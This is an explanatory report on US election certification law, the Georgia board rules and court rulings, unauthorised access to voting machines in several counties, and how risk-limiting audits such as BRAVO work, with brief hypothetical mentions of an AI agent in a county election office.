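A judge dismissed Adams's first lawsuit because it named the county board and its elections director, and Georgia law allows such suits only against the government itself. She sued again, this time naming the county, and asked Judge Robert McBurney to declare that her duties were discretionary and that she was entitled to full access to election materials. He ruled on 14 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election.

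Adams argued that she could not keep her oath to "prevent any fraud, deceit, or abuse" if she had to certify whatever staff gave her. The election code also tells officials who discover error or fraud to certify the votes "justly", which her lawyers read as a power to leave tainted votes out. In the Fulton County Superior Court's *Final Order*, McBurney answered that her oath also bound her to follow Georgia's laws. He read "justly" to mean in accordance with the rest of the section, which lets county officials correct only basic tabulation errors. If they suspect fraud, they must report it to the district attorney and certify anyway.

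Adams had a better point that much of the job involves judgment, and McBurney agreed. If a precinct reports more votes than voters, county officials must investigate, but the law does not limit how they do it as long as they finish by the certification deadline. Her lawyers compared certification to a police officer's duty to secure stray livestock, which is mandatory but leaves the method to the officer. McBurney called several of their arguments reasonable, but he said that whatever label a court gave the duty, an official "still must do it and do it by a time certain".

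He ruled that no board member may refuse to certify or abstain "under any circumstance". In a partial win for Adams, he also said staff should promptly give board members the information they need, unless the law protects it from disclosure. But a delay in providing it does not justify withholding a vote. In November he denied her separate request for an order requiring the elections director to hand over records before the deadline.

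Georgia's history supports him. After an 1898 election in Coffee County, Democratic officials refused to certify one precinct's returns over minor procedural complaints. Without that precinct, their party would have won two races by a handful of votes. The state Supreme Court ordered them to certify every precinct, reasoning that such officials "were not selected for their knowledge of the law", according to the Brennan Center.

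Adams appealed on or shortly before 24 October (Brumback 2024, *Republican election official in crucial Georgia appeals order saying she must certify*). McBurney's order was only a trial court's ruling and did not decide whether the Reasonable Inquiry Rule was valid. Both the rule and the duty to certify soon reached the state's highest court in Turner's case.

### The October rulings on the board's rules

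On 15 October 2024 McBurney temporarily blocked the Hand Count Rule at the request of Cobb County's election board. The rule was due to take effect on 22 October, a week after early voting began and two weeks before election day, according to the Fulton County Superior Court's *Order on Various Pending Motions* (2024). He thought the state board might be right about the policy but that the timing was "quite wrong", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. He did not find that the state board had exceeded its powers.

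The next day Judge Thomas Cox went much further in Turner's case and struck down seven rules, including the three on inquiry, examination and hand counting. He held that the board could make rules only to carry out laws the legislature had passed. He also ordered the state to immediately tell all election officials that the rules were void, according to Good Morning America's *Georgia judge invalidates controversial election rules* (2024). Michael Whatley, who chaired the Republican National Committee, accused Cox of "judicial activism" and defended the rules as common sense.

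On 22 October the state Supreme Court unanimously refused to suspend Cox's order or speed up the appeal. The seven rules therefore did not apply to the November election.

### What the Georgia Supreme Court decided

The court decided *Republican National Committee et al. v. Eternal Vigilance Action, Inc. et al* on 10 June 2025. Writing for all the justices, Chief Justice Peterson (2025) first held that the organisations could not sue, because the rules violated no rights of their own. As voters, Turner and his fellow plaintiff James Hall could challenge the five rules that threatened their right to cast a ballot or have it counted.

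The main question was how much lawmaking a legislature may hand to an agency. Georgia's constitution reserves lawmaking to the legislature, so a statute that lets an agency make rules must give it clear limits. But in 1990 the court had upheld a statute that let a state commission approve the taking of property when this was "reasonable, necessary, and in the public interest". By that standard, an instruction to promote uniform and orderly elections was also clear enough. Peterson acknowledged that the State Election Board would win under the 1990 decision, which the court overruled.

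The justices then read the board's powers narrowly, concluding that it may implement and enforce the election code but may not "go beyond, change, or contradict" it. Peterson compared each rule that the voters could challenge with the section of the code it was supposed to implement.

| Rule | What it did | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Inquiry | Required an inquiry before certification | Invalid | The code sets out the checks and requires certification even after officials find error or fraud |
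| Examination | Let county board members examine all election-related documents | Invalid | The code allows this review only for a precinct with excess votes |
| Hand Count | Required poll officers to count ballots by hand | Invalid | Officials must scan or seal ballots as soon as voting ends, but the rule let them wait until the next day |
| Drop Box ID | Required photo ID from people delivering someone else's absentee ballot | Invalid | The code has no such requirement |
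| Drop Box Surveillance | Required video surveillance of drop boxes outside voting hours | Valid | The code already requires constant surveillance |
| Poll Watcher | Gave party observers access to more areas | Undecided | It did not affect casting or counting votes, so voters could not challenge it |
| Daily Reporting | Required daily public totals of early and absentee voters | Undecided | Voters could not challenge it, for the same reason |

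The state's highest court agreed with McBurney that the code requires county officials to certify even when they find a problem. Peterson added that officials can still correct error or fraud, but by means other than the "unilateral decision" of a county board. The ruling makes the outcome of Adams's appeal less important.

The plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims in August 2025, according to Eternal Vigilance Action's *Plaintiffs' O.C.G.A. § 9-11-41(a)(1)(B) Notice of Dismissal* (2025). The parties to the Cobb County case agreed to end it that October. Neither lawsuit now blocks the rules on poll watchers and daily reporting, though the plaintiffs in both cases kept the right to sue again.

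### Why a board's rule is harder than a memo

Eastman's memos had no legal force, so Pence could ignore them once his lawyer found their reasoning unsound. Georgia's rules came from a body with rulemaking power, and county officials normally have to follow such rules until a court sets them aside. A county that ignored one because its own lawyer thought it invalid would have been overriding the state's election authority, much as Cochise County's supervisors did.

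In September 2024 a careful lawyer could also have concluded that the rules were valid. The 1990 precedent was still good law, and Peterson later wrote that the wording of the board's powers seemed, on its face, to support it. The decision to overrule that precedent concerned the powers of state agencies generally, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia high court rejects election board's rules for hand counts and inquiries* (2025) compared it to U.S. Supreme Court rulings that had weakened federal agencies. A county election director could hardly have been expected to predict the decision.

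Hall, who sat on the Chatham County election board, swore in a declaration that he did not know whether to follow the election code or the new rules. He feared legal consequences if he chose wrongly. Cox told him which to follow before the election, but the Supreme Court later held that wanting certainty does not by itself give someone the right to sue. It sent the question of whether Hall could sue as a board member back to the trial court, and the plaintiffs dropped the case before that court decided it. An official in the same position today could still sue as a voter over a rule that threatens the counting of votes, but might have no way to get a ruling on other rules.

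But Hall could tell when his county had to certify without knowing whether the inquiry rule was valid. The code set the deadline, the secretary of state's guidance gave it as 5 p.m. on 12 November, and the state board admitted that the deadline existed. A county board could have obeyed both the rule and the code by making whatever inquiries it had time for and then certifying.

The Hand Count Rule was harder to reconcile with the code. Where a county scans its ballots centrally, the code requires poll officers to seal the ballot boxes as soon as voting ends, but the rule required them to open the boxes and count the ballots. If the courts had not intervened, officials there would have had to choose which to follow.

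If the director's memo in the imagined county were instead a state board rule requiring an inquiry, the AI agent could not treat it as one lawyer's opinion. The agent could still check whether the rule's text changed the deadline, and the Georgia rule's text did not.

### Stronger duties in Michigan and Colorado

Michigan's voters put the duty to certify into the state constitution in 2022, two years after the deadlock in Wayne County. Under the amendment, certification is a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of each board and each of its members. County canvassers must base it solely on the returns from their polling places and absentee counting boards, and on "any corrected returns". The last phrase lets a board certify the right figures when staff find and fix a mistake during the canvass.

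Because Michigan's duty to certify is in its constitution, neither the legislature nor a state agency can weaken it on its own. If a Michigan agency adopted Georgia's inquiry rule, the rule would directly conflict with the constitution, and no court would have to settle how much power the agency had. Boulder County's Republicans raised the drawback that a member who cannot refuse to certify adds little assurance. Michigan relies instead on the canvass and on recounts after certification to check the results.

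Michigan also has a backup that does not depend on a judge. If a county misses its deadline of 14 days after the election, the state board takes over the records and must certify by the 20th day. The county pays the full cost, and its canvassers must be present while the state board does the work, according to Protect Democracy's *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). Both the amendment and this procedure applied in November 2026.

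Colorado, which passed an election security act in 2022, also has a backup of this kind, so refusals in six counties did not stop certification in 2026. Supporters can point out that this avoids a lawsuit in every county that objects. But it also meant that Secretary of State Jena Griswold, a Democrat, certified over the objections of local Republicans, which is unlikely to reassure people who already distrust the count.

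### Arizona and the missing county

Arizona tried a harsher rule in the 2023 edition of its election manual, which told the secretary of state to complete the statewide canvass without the votes of any county that had not sent its results by the deadline. The argument for this rule is that the state has its own deadline, and one county should not be able to stop everyone else's winners from taking office. The threat might also make a county board reconsider withholding its results.

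The provision would have harmed voters who had done nothing wrong. When Cochise County refused to certify in 2022, the votes of up to 61,000 people were at risk, according to *Election Boards*, an article by the advocacy group Voting Rights Lab. The provision could also have given boards a reason to refuse, because a board whose county had favoured the other party could have removed its votes from a close statewide race by missing the deadline.

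A federal judge blocked the provision before the 2024 election, and the state appealed. It did not apply to any county in 2026, because all 15 certified. Under the manual, county boards still have no authority to reject the results, according to Protect Democracy. Michigan handles the same problem without discarding anyone's vote: the state obtains the county's records and finishes the work itself.

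### Who controls the boards

Georgia's legislature had already changed the State Election Board before the board adopted the 2024 rules. A 2021 law, S.B. 202, ended the board's oversight by Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, who had refused to "find" votes for Trump, and in 2024 he lost his seat on it. Voting Rights Lab argues that his removal cleared the way for partisan members and the rules they adopted.

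The 2021 law also lets the state board suspend a county's election superintendent, which in many counties is the county election board, and appoint a replacement. The argument for this power is that a state needs some remedy when a county runs its elections badly. It could also help get results certified, because McBurney listed suspension among the penalties for officials who fail to perform their duties. Critics fear that a partisan state board could take over a county whose voters favour the other party, and the 2024 rules make that fear easier to understand. But any replacement would still have to certify by the same deadline. The power was still in the election code when Peterson cited it in June 2025.

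North Carolina's Republican legislature overrode the governor's veto in late 2024 to move the power to appoint election boards from the governor, a Democrat, to the state auditor, a Republican. Voting Rights Lab says the purpose was to guarantee Republican majorities. Defenders can reply that the governor's appointees had given Democrats the majority, and that the auditor is also an elected official. The governor sued, but appeals courts let the transfer take effect in 2025 while the case continued.

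The new state board's record is mixed. It agreed to a settlement with the Justice Department that requires 241,000 voters to update their registrations, and in April 2026 it voted to send the state's voter list to the Department of Homeland Security to be checked against SAVE. But in March it refused an unusual hand recount that Phil Berger, the Republican leader of the state Senate, had requested after losing his primary. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but only weak evidence about partisanship, because Berger's opponent was also a Republican.

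Control of this board affects certification because the board has strong powers over the counties. If a county's canvass does not arrive on time, the state board can obtain the records directly. It can also remove a county board member for neglect, fraud or "any other satisfactory cause", as it did with the two Surry County members in 2023. That last phrase is broad enough that a state board hostile to a result could try to use it to remove county members who insisted on certifying.

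## Who can authorise access to voting equipment?

The lawyer in the imagined county argues in a memo that certification can wait until someone has inspected the voting machines. Since 2020, people looking for proof of fraud have gained access to machines or ballots in several counties, and each time someone claimed the authority to let them in: a judge in Michigan, local officials in Georgia and Pennsylvania, and a county clerk in Colorado. In December 2020 the White House considered a federal seizure of voting machines, and in January 2026 the FBI seized ballots under a search warrant.

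### Custody of machines and ballots

Counties usually own or lease their voting machines but do not fully control them. A state official, normally the secretary of state, approves the systems that counties may use, sets their security rules and can withdraw approval. Ballots often have a separate custodian. In Georgia, for example, the clerk of the county's court keeps them under seal after an election, so the officials who ran the count cannot hand them over.

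The chain of custody is the written record of who has held a machine or a box of ballots, when they received it and how they secured it. Staff log each transfer and note the numbers on tamper-evident seals, so a broken seal or a missing entry is easy to spot. This record gives people reason to trust a later hand count of the ballots.

Election officials need a custody record for each voting machine because testing alone can't show that the machine is unaltered. A technician can compare the installed software with the approved copy, but someone who had unsupervised access may have altered the components that the comparison relies on. Reinstalling the software doesn't remove this doubt. Once the chain of custody is broken, the state may therefore withdraw its approval without finding any change. The county then has to replace every machine that person could have reached, as Maricopa County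 did after the Arizona Senate's review of its 2020 election.

### Antrim County, Michigan: a judge's order

Antrim County's first results in 2020 wrongly showed Joe Biden ahead because the clerk made a mistake when updating the machines. William Bailey, a resident, sued, partly over a village marijuana proposal that had passed by one vote after officials damaged some ballots during a recount. On 4 December Judge Kevin Elsenheimer let Bailey's experts examine the county's tabulators.

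The experts, from the Texas company Allied Security Operations Group, published their report ten days later. They classed 68% of the entries in one log as errors and claimed that its designers had built the voting system to produce fraud. On 17 December officials counted the county's presidential ballots by hand, and Donald Trump's margin changed by 12 votes. Alex Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who studied the machines for the state, later found that human error explained the first results and that the experts had misread the log. Elsenheimer dismissed the suit in May 2021, and an appeals court upheld his decision.

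The judge's order made the inspection lawful, but it had no bearing on whether the inspectors were right. Trump's supporters nevertheless cited the inspectors' report for weeks. The hand count was better evidence because it did not depend on the machines or on anyone's interpretation of their logs.

### Coffee County, Georgia, and Fulton County, Pennsylvania: local permission

On 7 January 2021 a forensics firm working for Sidney Powell, a lawyer allied with Trump, visited the election office in Coffee County, Georgia. Misty Hampton, the county's elections supervisor, let the firm in. Trump's allies described access "by written invitation" in text messages to each other, and Powell's lawyers later argued that nobody could have stolen data that local officials had agreed to share.

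No court ruled on that argument. The Georgia racketeering indictment of 2023 covered the visit, and Powell and Scott Hall, a bail bondsman who was there, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The charges against Hampton ended with the rest of the case in November 2025. The pleas suggest that the invitation was a weak defence, although both defendants may also have pleaded guilty to avoid a felony trial.

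Georgia's secretary of state replaced Coffee County's equipment in 2022, but outsiders already had copies of the voting system's software, and the whole state uses that system.

Fulton County, a small rural county in Pennsylvania, has a stronger claim to have acted lawfully. Its commissioners also serve as its election board, which state law makes responsible for maintaining the county's voting machines. After the 2020 election, two of the three commissioners, both Republicans, let a company called Wake TSI examine the machines. The company said the election was well run but listed some concerns. In July 2021 the state barred outside inspections of this kind and withdrew its approval of the county's machines, so Fulton had to replace them.

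The county sued. In January 2022 the state Supreme Court blocked another planned inspection while the case continued, but that July the county let a different company examine the old machines anyway. The justices held the county in contempt in 2023 and ordered it to help pay the state's legal costs.

### Mesa County, Colorado: a clerk's duty to keep records

Tina Peters, the Republican clerk of Mesa County, was the lawful custodian of the county's voting equipment. In 2021 she brought an outside computer expert to a software update under another man's name, and voting system passwords later appeared online. Colorado's secretary of state barred the county from using the equipment, and the county replaced it.

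Peters feared that the update would erase some records of the 2020 election, and said she was preserving evidence. Federal law requires election officials to keep records of a federal election for 22 months, so in 2021 they still had to keep the 2020 records. But that duty does not give a clerk the power to decide who may copy the records, and if Peters thought the update would break the law, she could have asked a judge to stop it.

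In August 2024 jurors convicted her on seven counts, including three of attempting to influence a public servant and one of conspiracy to commit criminal impersonation. They acquitted her on three other counts, including identity theft, according to Denver7's *Colorado Court of Appeals rules to throw out current sentence*. Judge Matthew Barrett called her a "charlatan" and sentenced her to nine years.

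Her supporters see this as punishment for dissent. John Case, one of her lawyers, said the state had punished her for criticising an "insecure and illegal voting system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado court orders resentencing for former county clerk in election fraud scheme* (2026). In April 2026 Colorado's Court of Appeals upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had partly punished her for protected speech. Judge Ted Tow wrote that her offence was not her belief in election fraud but "her deceitful actions in her attempt to gather evidence" of it, according to CPR News' *Tina Peters to be re-sentenced after appeals court finds issue* (2026).

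Trump had pardoned Peters in December 2025, but the appeals court held that the pardon did not cover her state convictions and rejected her claim to immunity under federal law. On 15 May, before Barrett could resentence her, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, commuted her sentence. In his clemency letter he called the crimes "very serious" but the sentence unusually long for a first-time, nonviolent offender, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Colorado governor commutes sentence of Trump-supporting former elections clerk*. The state's county clerks' association said it was "furious".

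Peters left prison on 1 June and repeated her claim on Steve Bannon's programme that voting machines had cheated Trump (Riccardi 2026, *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*). Later that month, a federal appeals court dismissed her separate request for release as moot (Colorado Politics 2026, *10th Circuit dismisses Tina Peters’ challenge to confinement as moot*). Her parole does not bar her from working in elections, and a California elections office has shown interest in her (Slevin 2026, *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again*).

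### The draft order of December 2020

The Antrim report also reached the White House. An unsigned executive order dated 16 December 2020 cited it as grounds for the defence secretary to seize voting machines and election records. The order would have given him 60 days to deliver a final assessment, putting the deadline after the end of Trump's term on 20 January.

Trump discussed seizing voting machines with Powell and other allies on 18 December. Lawyers from the White House counsel's office argued against it, and he never signed the draft order. If he had, county officials would have received a presidential order citing real statutes, possibly with soldiers to enforce it. They could not have determined on the spot whether it was legal, but they could have seen that no judge had approved it.

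The officials who might handle such a request today are different. According to ProPublica, David Harvilicz, the Homeland Security official who oversees the security of voting machines, co-founded an AI company with someone who helped devise Trump's claims about Antrim County.

### The FBI warrant in Fulton County, Georgia

Georgia's State Election Board subpoenaed Fulton County's 2020 election records in November 2024, and the county's election board challenged the subpoena in court. In October 2025 the Justice Department wrote to the county board asking to inspect the ballots and other records. The board replied that the clerk of court held them under seal. The department then wrote to the clerk, and in December it sued her under a federal statute that lets the attorney general inspect election records. Later that month Judge Robert McBurney ordered the county to give the state board the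 records at the state board's expense. The county estimated the cost at about $400,000.

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents took more than 600 boxes of records from a Georgia county before the clerk had handed anything over. They needed a second warrant because the first covered the county's election warehouse but not the part that the clerk controlled. The investigation began with a referral from Kurt Olsen, who worked to overturn Trump's defeat in 2020 and is now his director of election security. These details come from *Pitts v. United States* (2026), in which Judge J. P. Boulee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia refused on 6 May to order the records returned.

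In the affidavit supporting the warrant, an FBI agent listed missing ballot images, ballots that staff may have scanned twice, unsigned tabulator tapes and absentee ballots with no folds. He wrote that these would be crimes if someone had caused them intentionally. One of his witnesses thought the duplicates had favoured Trump and not changed the outcome. Earlier reviews had found "extremely sloppy" handling of absentee ballots by the county but no fraud, and three counts, one of them by hand, had confirmed Biden's win in Georgia.

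Boulee agreed with the county that parts of the affidavit were misleading. For example, the agent had presented an unfinished recount total as though the county had reported it as final. But the judge noted that the affidavit also contained considerable contrary evidence. To get the records back, the county had to show "callous disregard" for its constitutional rights, a much harder test than showing that the warrant was flawed.

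The county also argued that the criminal case was a pretext for getting round the civil lawsuits. Fulton County's *Petitioners’ Supplemental Brief* (2026) pointed out that the FBI did not open a full investigation until 14 January. Boulee answered that Olsen had made his referral on the morning of 5 January, hours before the clerk asked the court to dismiss the federal suit. His inference from the timing is reasonable. But he had also barred the county from questioning the agent and denied its request for the department's internal messages, so the county had to prove bad faith without the evidence most likely to show it.

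Other Georgia officials supported the search. Current and former members of the state and Fulton County election boards defended the affidavit in the *Brief of Current and Former Georgia Election Officials as Amici Curiae* (2026). Nick Penniman, who runs the advocacy group Issue One, noted that two state board members had been witnesses for the affidavit (Penniman 2026, *Fulton County FBI raid previews Trump’s 2026 election interference plan*).

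The county's conduct weakened its case. Its clerk had asked in 2024 for permission to destroy the records, and its elections director told agents they could "make paper airplanes" with them. Boulee left open the possibility that the county could later show callous disregard if the government keeps the records for a long time without charging anyone.

The Justice Department has since sought the names and contact details of Fulton's 2020 election workers through a grand jury. In its *Supplemental Brief in Support of Its Motion to Quash* (2026), the county's election board calls the demand an "arbitrary fishing expedition" into offences too old to prosecute. No ruling on that motion has been reported. The FBI has also subpoenaed records of an audit of Maricopa County's 2020 election, and the Justice Department has demanded Wayne County's 2024 ballots, according to the Associated Press' *Justice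 Department can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia’s Fulton County* (2026).

The State Election Board is still seeking its copy of the digital files that the FBI returned to Fulton County. On 24 November Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe gave the county a day to hand them over, but she paused her order the next day while the county appeals, according to ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026). She had required officials to confirm only that the files matched what the FBI had sent, and noted that the officials had not otherwise vouched for the files, according to CBS News' *Judge orders Fulton County to turn over 2020 election records*. Georgia's officials can no longer tell from their own logs what has happened to the ballots since January, though the FBI presumably keeps its own custody records.

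### What a custodian could have checked

| Demand | What the custodian could have seen that day | Was it authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Antrim: let experts examine tabulators | A judge's signed order | Yes |
| Coffee: let a private firm in | An invitation, but no order from a court or the state | Almost certainly not |
| Fulton, Pennsylvania, after the 2020 election | Permission from a majority of the commissioners | Unclear |
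| Fulton, Pennsylvania, July 2022 | A Supreme Court order blocking inspection | No |
| Mesa: admit a visitor to the update | A false name | No |
| Draft order: surrender the machines | No signature | No |
| Fulton, Georgia: Justice Department letter to the county board | The clerk held the ballots | The board could not comply |
| Fulton, Georgia: the second warrant | A magistrate's signature and the correct place | Yes |

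Only the first Pennsylvania inspection would have required a custodian to interpret the law, and she could have asked the state before allowing it. The election was over, and no legal deadline required an inspection that week. Waiting for an answer about access to machines is usually safe, unlike delaying certification.

A custodian served with a warrant can check the signature, the address and the list of items, and can record what leaves the building, but any challenge has to come afterwards. A letter or a subpoena gives her time to go to court first, as Fulton County did for more than a year.

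In Coffee and Mesa counties, the person in charge of the office gave the improper permission. Two members of Peters's staff pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the Mesa breach. If an AI agent controlled access to a county's equipment, the election director could likewise ask it to let a stranger in.

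## What can an audit prove about a result?

Where voters mark paper ballots, officials can test the vote totals with a risk-limiting audit, which needs only a random sample of the ballots. A few hundred are often enough, even in a large county. The audit works whatever has happened to the machines, and it is a better test than inspecting them, which the lawyer's memo in the imagined county assumes is necessary before anyone can trust the totals.

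In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack defined a voting system as software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A scanner that reads paper ballots meets the definition, because altering its program does not change the ballots. A touchscreen that stores votes only in its own memory does not, because a faulty program could corrupt the only record. Software independence only means that evidence of an error exists, so somebody still has to look for it.

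A risk-limiting audit determines how many paper ballots officials check by hand. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve the reported winner when a full hand count would show that someone else won. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of going to a full hand count, which corrects it. The limit is not the chance that the reported outcome is wrong, which may be tiny. The audit also doesn't confirm exact totals, and it can properly approve a result that is off by several hundred votes if the right candidate won. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) points out that officials could reduce the risk to zero by counting every ballot by hand every time. The audit's statistical rules let them stop earlier while keeping the risk within the limit.

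### The BRAVO test

In ballot polling, auditors read randomly drawn ballots and need only the reported result from the machines. The most popular method, according to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012.

In a race between two candidates, let s be the winner's reported share of the vote and α the risk limit. The auditors keep a running number, T, which starts at 1. They multiply T by s/0.5 each time they draw a vote for the reported winner and by (1 − s)/0.5 each time they draw a vote for the loser. They stop and approve the outcome when T reaches 1/α. If that never happens, they count every ballot.

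The 0.5 in these fractions is the chance of drawing a vote for the reported winner if the race was tied, the closest outcome in which the reported winner did not win. If the reported shares are right, that chance is s. T therefore measures how much better the sample fits the reported result than a tie.

To see why auditors can safely stop when T reaches 1/α, suppose the race was a tie. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply T by 2s or by 2(1 − s), which average to 1. T behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow. His chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise he would have more than his original dollar on average, which fair bets don't allow. If the reported winner lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even lower. Because this limit covers the chance of ever reaching $20, auditors can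 check T after every ballot without increasing the risk. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) gives the formal version of the argument.

For a reported result of 55 to 45 and a 5% risk limit, each sampled vote for the winner multiplies T by 1.1, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the audit can stop once T reaches 20. After 100 ballots that split 55 to 45, T is about 1.65. After 300 in the same proportion, it is about 4.5. After 600, with 330 votes for the winner and 270 for the loser, it is 20.2 and the auditors can stop.

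So officials should expect to read about 600 ballots, though the number could be much larger or smaller by chance. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests starting with two to four times the expected number, which gives roughly a 90% chance of not needing a second draw. The number of voters hardly matters, because 600 ballots are as informative about five million as about 50,000. The expected sample is roughly 2 × ln(1/α) divided by the square of the margin, so a five-point race needs about 2,400 ballots and a one-point race about 60,000.

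BRAVO can end up examining every ballot when the reported winner is right but the reported shares are wrong. Suppose officials report a 70–30 split but the voters actually split 60–40. Each vote for the winner multiplies T by 1.4 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.6, so T tends to drift slightly downwards. According to *ClipAudit* (2017), which gives this example, BRAVO would probably examine all 50,000 ballots in the election. Rivest's alternative test avoids the problem, but in an accurately reported 60–40 race it needed about 143 ballots on average, compared with 119 for BRAVO.

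### Comparing ballots with the machine's record

A scanner can also store its reading of each ballot. In a ballot-comparison audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of it. This method takes about a tenth as many ballots in the 55–45 race.

If the reported winner of that race had not won, the machines would have got the margin wrong by at least ten points. Misreading one ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the scanner gives a loser's vote to the winner. So at least 5% of the ballots would have to be wrong, and the chance of drawing 59 at random without finding any of them is less than 5%. Practical methods need a few more ballots because they allow for an occasional harmless error.

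The advantage grows in closer races, because halving the margin only doubles the sample. A planning sheet from the Colorado Secretary of State, which uses a 3% risk limit, lists a sample of 95 ballots for a statewide primary with a margin of 7.68% and 195 for one with a margin of 3.74%. Both margins are percentages of all of the about 1.07 million ballot cards in the state's audit, including cards that did not contain the race.

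Colorado's counties submit their lists of ballots and scanner records before anyone knows which ballots the state will choose. On 13 July 2026, after the state's primary, people rolled 20 dice one at a time at the secretary of state's office, and software used the 20 digits to pick the ballots. Only two members of the public came to roll, according to The Colorado Sun's *Ballot count offers window into Colorado's election safeguards* (2026). The state publishes a video of the meeting and the audit software's code, so an outsider can repeat the selection. Adams County (2026) examined 191 of its 95,537 ballot cards and found no discrepancies, and Boulder County (2026) found none in 289 of more than 100,000.

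David Brown, the Boulder County Republican who refused to certify in both July and November, wants auditors to compare the paper ballots with the machine's scanned images as well as its spreadsheet of votes. Checking the images could help explain a discrepancy, but the totals come from the spreadsheet, so the existing comparison already checks the votes that determine the winner.

### Later methods

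Stark's SHANGRLA framework extends auditing to many kinds of election by turning each one into questions about averages. In a two-candidate race, it scores a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and a blank ballot as one half, so Alice won only if the average exceeds one half. In a more complicated election, such as one with ranked ballots, auditors write down several statements that, if all true, mean the reported winner won. They score the ballots for each statement and stop when they have confirmed every one. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020) explains how this works for ranked ballots.

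Stark's later method, ALPHA, repairs BRAVO's weakness by replacing the fixed reported share with an estimate that auditors update from the ballots they have already drawn. They set the estimate before seeing the next ballot, so each bet is still fair in a tie and the risk limit holds. However, any method must check many ballots when a race is very close. In one very close Israeli election, ALPHA's version for batches would have needed about 99% of the ballots, according to *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023).

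### What the paper cannot show

A risk-limiting audit tests whether officials counted the paper ballots correctly, not whether the voters were eligible. In July 2026 New Jersey's governor said that the state had mistakenly registered 6,600 noncitizens in 2023 and 2024, and that hundreds of them had cast ballots. Auditors would have counted those ballots as marked. Election workers separate postal ballots from their signed envelopes to keep votes secret, so auditors could not have found and removed those cast by noncitizens. The audit also does not test whether officials were right to reject a ballot over its signature.

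The paper ballots may be unsound, because someone could swap, add or remove them before the audit. Auditors work from a manifest, a list of the boxes and how many ballots each contains, so an audit can miss ballots that the list omits. If auditors cannot find a ballot they have drawn, they can assume the worst, as *SOBA* (2011) does by counting it as a vote for the runner-up. Colorado also compares the ballot count in each county's manifest with the number of scanner records, and the two figures matched in Adams County. In Lucas County, Ohio, a manifest compiled from the physical ballots would have shown 2,567 more ballots than records, whatever the margin in the statehouse race.

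Audits are also limited when a machine prints the ballot. Most Georgia voters choose their candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a sheet with a code for the scanner and readable text for the voter. Auditors read the text, so they can catch a code that disagrees with it. But if the device printed the wrong candidate in both, only the voter could notice, and many voters barely glance at the sheet. For this reason, Stark has disputed that Georgia's 2020 count was a risk-limiting audit.

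### Georgia's hand tally

Georgia held its first statewide audit in November 2020, and Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger chose to audit the presidential race. Joe Biden led by about 14,000 votes out of five million. At a 5% risk limit, a BRAVO audit would have required roughly 750,000 randomly drawn ballots, and finding them one by one would have taken longer than a full count. So workers in all 159 counties counted every ballot by hand, in about six days.

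The tally confirmed that Biden had won, but it also found that four counties had missed nearly 6,000 ballots between them, mainly because staff had not scanned some ballots in Floyd County or uploaded the votes from one memory card in Fayette County. Most of the missing votes were for Donald Trump and they cut Biden's lead, though not by nearly enough to change the winner. The counties corrected their machine totals before the state certified them. The final official margin came from a machine recount that Trump requested later, not from the hand tally.

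The hand-counted total differed from the machine total by about 0.1%, which is within the normal error of a hand count. Reviewers later found that staff in Fulton County had entered some batches twice in the audit's records. These mistakes are a reason not to treat the hand count as more exact than the machine count, but they were far too small to affect the audit's conclusion about who won.

Georgia now samples batches when the margin allows it. Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the state's counties checked 328 batches from a Republican primary for state utility regulator, with a 5% risk limit, and confirmed the outcome.

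### The Arizona Senate's review of Maricopa County

Republicans who controlled Arizona's Senate subpoenaed Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots and its voting machines after the 2020 election. The county objected that state law required it to keep the ballots sealed. In February 2021 Judge Timothy Thomason held that the subpoenas were valid and that the legislature could investigate elections in order to consider new laws. He did not decide how the Senate should count the ballots or what would follow if it reached a different total.

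Arizona already had an audit law, under which representatives of both parties choose vote centres and batches of early ballots for a hand count. In the July 2026 primary, the count covered five of 236 vote centres, according to Maricopa County (2026). The 2020 hand count had found no discrepancies. Two accredited testing laboratories hired by the county had also found no sign that anyone had manipulated the machines.

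Senate President Karen Fann gave the new work to Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida cybersecurity firm that had never audited an election. Its chief executive, Doug Logan, had shared claims on social media that Trump had lost the election because of fraud. The Senate agreed to pay $150,000, and groups led by Trump's allies, including Sidney Powell, Michael Flynn and the businessman Patrick Byrne, contributed about $5.7 million.

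The count began in April 2021 in a Phoenix arena. Cyber Ninjas tried to keep its procedures secret, but a judge ordered their release. On the first day, a reporter noticed that counters had blue pens, whose ink the county's scanners can read as a vote, and the firm replaced the pens. Workers examined ballots under ultraviolet light and then stopped. Some looked for traces of bamboo because of a rumour that ballots had come from Asia. Observers from the secretary of state's office reported that the counting rules changed during the count. Wake TSI, which had examined the machines in Fulton County, Pennsylvania, ran the hand count until mid-May, when another company took over.

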